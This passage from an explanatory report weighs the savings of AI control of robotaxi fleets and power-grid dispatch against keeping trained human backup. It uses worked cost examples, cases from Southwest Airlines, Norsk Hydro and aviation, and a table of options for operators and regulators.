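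No robotaxi fleet is known to have had a failure anywhere near this deadly, and the 10% is invented. But Koopman and Widen note that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it. If a staged release limited the update to a quarter of the cars, the failure would kill about 50 people, and the fleet would save a net 15 lives a year on average. If the cars were 80% safer, the risk of the original failure would cancel, on average, only a quarter of the 80 lives saved each year.

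### The price of reserve staff

If a remote agent costs $30 an hour, one agent for every 10 cars costs $3.00 per car-hour, and one for every 40 costs $0.75, which is $2.25 less. For the earlier fleet of 800 cars, moving from 10 to 40 cars per agent cuts the number of agents on duty from 80 to 20 and saves $1,800 an hour.

On an ordinary day, 20 agents are enough, and passengers would hardly notice the cut from 80. But in the earlier surge of ten requests per car each hour, 20 agents could keep only 120 cars moving, while 80 could keep 480 moving, so any staff the company considered idle on an ordinary day were its reserve for a surge.

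Most of the labour saving comes from replacing a driver in every car with one agent for every ten cars. If drivers and agents each cost $30 an hour, this saves $27 per car-hour. Going on to 40 cars per agent saves only another $2.25, about 8% of the total saving. If each car gave two rides an hour, a company that kept one agent for every ten cars would have to charge a little over a dollar more per ride.

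Standby staff could be a cheaper compromise. Paying 60 trained people $5 an hour to be ready to log in costs

60 × 5 ÷ 800 ≈ $0.38 per car-hour.

They would need to start within minutes, and a regional power or network failure might cut off the ones who work from home.

### How a company can lose the ability to take over

A company can lose human override without ever deciding to give it up. Suppose a utility gives an AI system control of dispatch and keeps its operators as a backup. The AI saves money, and the utility passes the saving on to customers through lower prices, so its budget now depends on the AI. When operators retire, managers see little reason to replace people who rarely intervene. If 10% leave each year, the share that remains after seven years is

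0.9⁷ ≈ 48%.

The remaining operators get less practice. The utility also runs its lines closer to their limits, as in the example of the two parallel lines, which leaves less time to respond to a failure. The switch that returns the grid to manual control still works, but the utility may no longer have enough operators to use it safely. If training an operator takes two years, the utility cannot train replacements during an emergency.

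Each of these decisions can be reasonable on its own, which makes the overall loss hard to prevent. RAND expects energy companies to come under tremendous pressure to use AI to cut costs. Van Soest and colleagues also list dependence on a supplier as a risk. A utility that has discarded its old software may have to accept the supplier's terms.

Language models may not be able to replace the lost expertise. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reported in December 2025 that leading models had done poorly on EPRI's questions for grid professionals. GPT-5, which scored best, is now more than a year old, so newer models may do better. Even a model with excellent knowledge would not replace someone who can drive to a substation and move a switch.

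### Evidence from automated industries

Several cases support this account of gradual loss, including Uber's removal of the second person from its test cars before the Tempe crash. At Southwest Airlines, a winter storm in December 2022 caused more changes than the crew-scheduling software could handle. Staff tried to match crews to flights by hand and by telephone, and the airline cancelled nearly 17,000 flights in about ten days. The staff still knew how to schedule crews, but the airline had become too large for them to do it without working software.

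The Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro coped better when ransomware disabled its computers in March 2019. Its smelters kept running with more manual work, while output at its extrusion business initially fell to about half the normal level. Many workers there could still run the equipment without the company's network, so automation had not removed their ability to take over.

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that efficiency can be improved without losing safety or human control. Airlines moved from three-person to two-person cockpit crews and automated more of each flight, yet fatal accident rates fell greatly over the following decades. Better engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control also contributed. Regulators required simulator training for pilots, so airlines could not abolish it to save money. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, concerned about pilots'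 manual flying skills, urged airlines to let them fly by hand more often.

Losing manual control can also be harmless. Most buildings dismissed their lift operators during the 20th century, and few could bring them back. A failed lift doesn't need a driver because it can usually stop and hold its position, which a power grid cannot do.

These examples are too few to show how often automation causes a company to lose its ability to take over, and disasters attract more study than successful fallbacks do. The examples do suggest that a company is more likely to keep that ability if a regulator sets a minimum or the work itself keeps people in practice.

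### Why less human control may still be worth it

Human control also leads to deaths. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, and RAND attributes over 90% of crashes to human error. Automation would not prevent all of those crashes, because software also makes errors. But in the example region, keeping human drivers when cars that are 80% safer are available results in 80 avoidable deaths a year. Anyone who defends human control has to count those deaths as well as the accidents that a person might prevent.

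Efficiency can also pay for redundancy. Suppose AI dispatch cuts a utility's $500 million fuel bill by 2%, saving $10 million a year. In the earlier dispatch failure, two operators were too few and four were enough. Keeping two extra people on each of five crews, at $200,000 a person, costs

2 × 5 × 200,000 = $2 million a year,

or a fifth of the saving. The utility could keep its human backup and still save $8 million.

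Efficiency and human control need not always conflict, because a company can use the savings from AI control to pay for reserve staff. But companies may not spend the money this way. Once the savings have gone to lower prices or higher dividends, paying for reserve staff looks like a new expense, so the company should commit the money before the AI takes control.

### Choices for operators and regulators

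| Choice | What it protects | What it costs in these examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the AI advisory | A person's approval of each action | Operators' time and some of the efficiency gain |
| Keep a spare margin on power lines | Time to respond after a fault | 200 megawatts of capacity |
| Set a minimum number of operators and train them regularly | People able to take over | $2 million a year, plus training |
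| Pay trained remote staff to stand by | Help for cars in a surge | $0.38 per car-hour |
| Release updates in stages | Most of the fleet, if an update is faulty | Slower fixes and more versions to support |
| Expand the service in stages | The public, while evidence accumulates | Lives that a larger safe fleet would have saved |
| Replace the human backup with automatic protection | People harmed by mistaken interventions | New equipment and tests, and less ability to handle unforeseen faults |

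A company can adopt any of these measures by itself, but a competitor that does not may be able to charge less, so regulators have a reason to set the minimum for staff, spare margins and drills. They should base it on what people must be able to do in an emergency rather than on a fixed headcount, so that a company can reduce its staff if it shows that fewer people are enough.

The regulator could then require regular proof. A utility might run its grid under conventional control for one day a month, with the AI ready to resume. This would give up about

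12 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.3%

of the yearly saving, or $330,000 out of $10 million. Some of those days should be busy ones, because a quiet Sunday would not show whether operators could manage an evening peak. A robotaxi company has no drivers to return to, so its equivalent is to order part of its fleet to park during a busy hour and time how long the cars take to clear the street.
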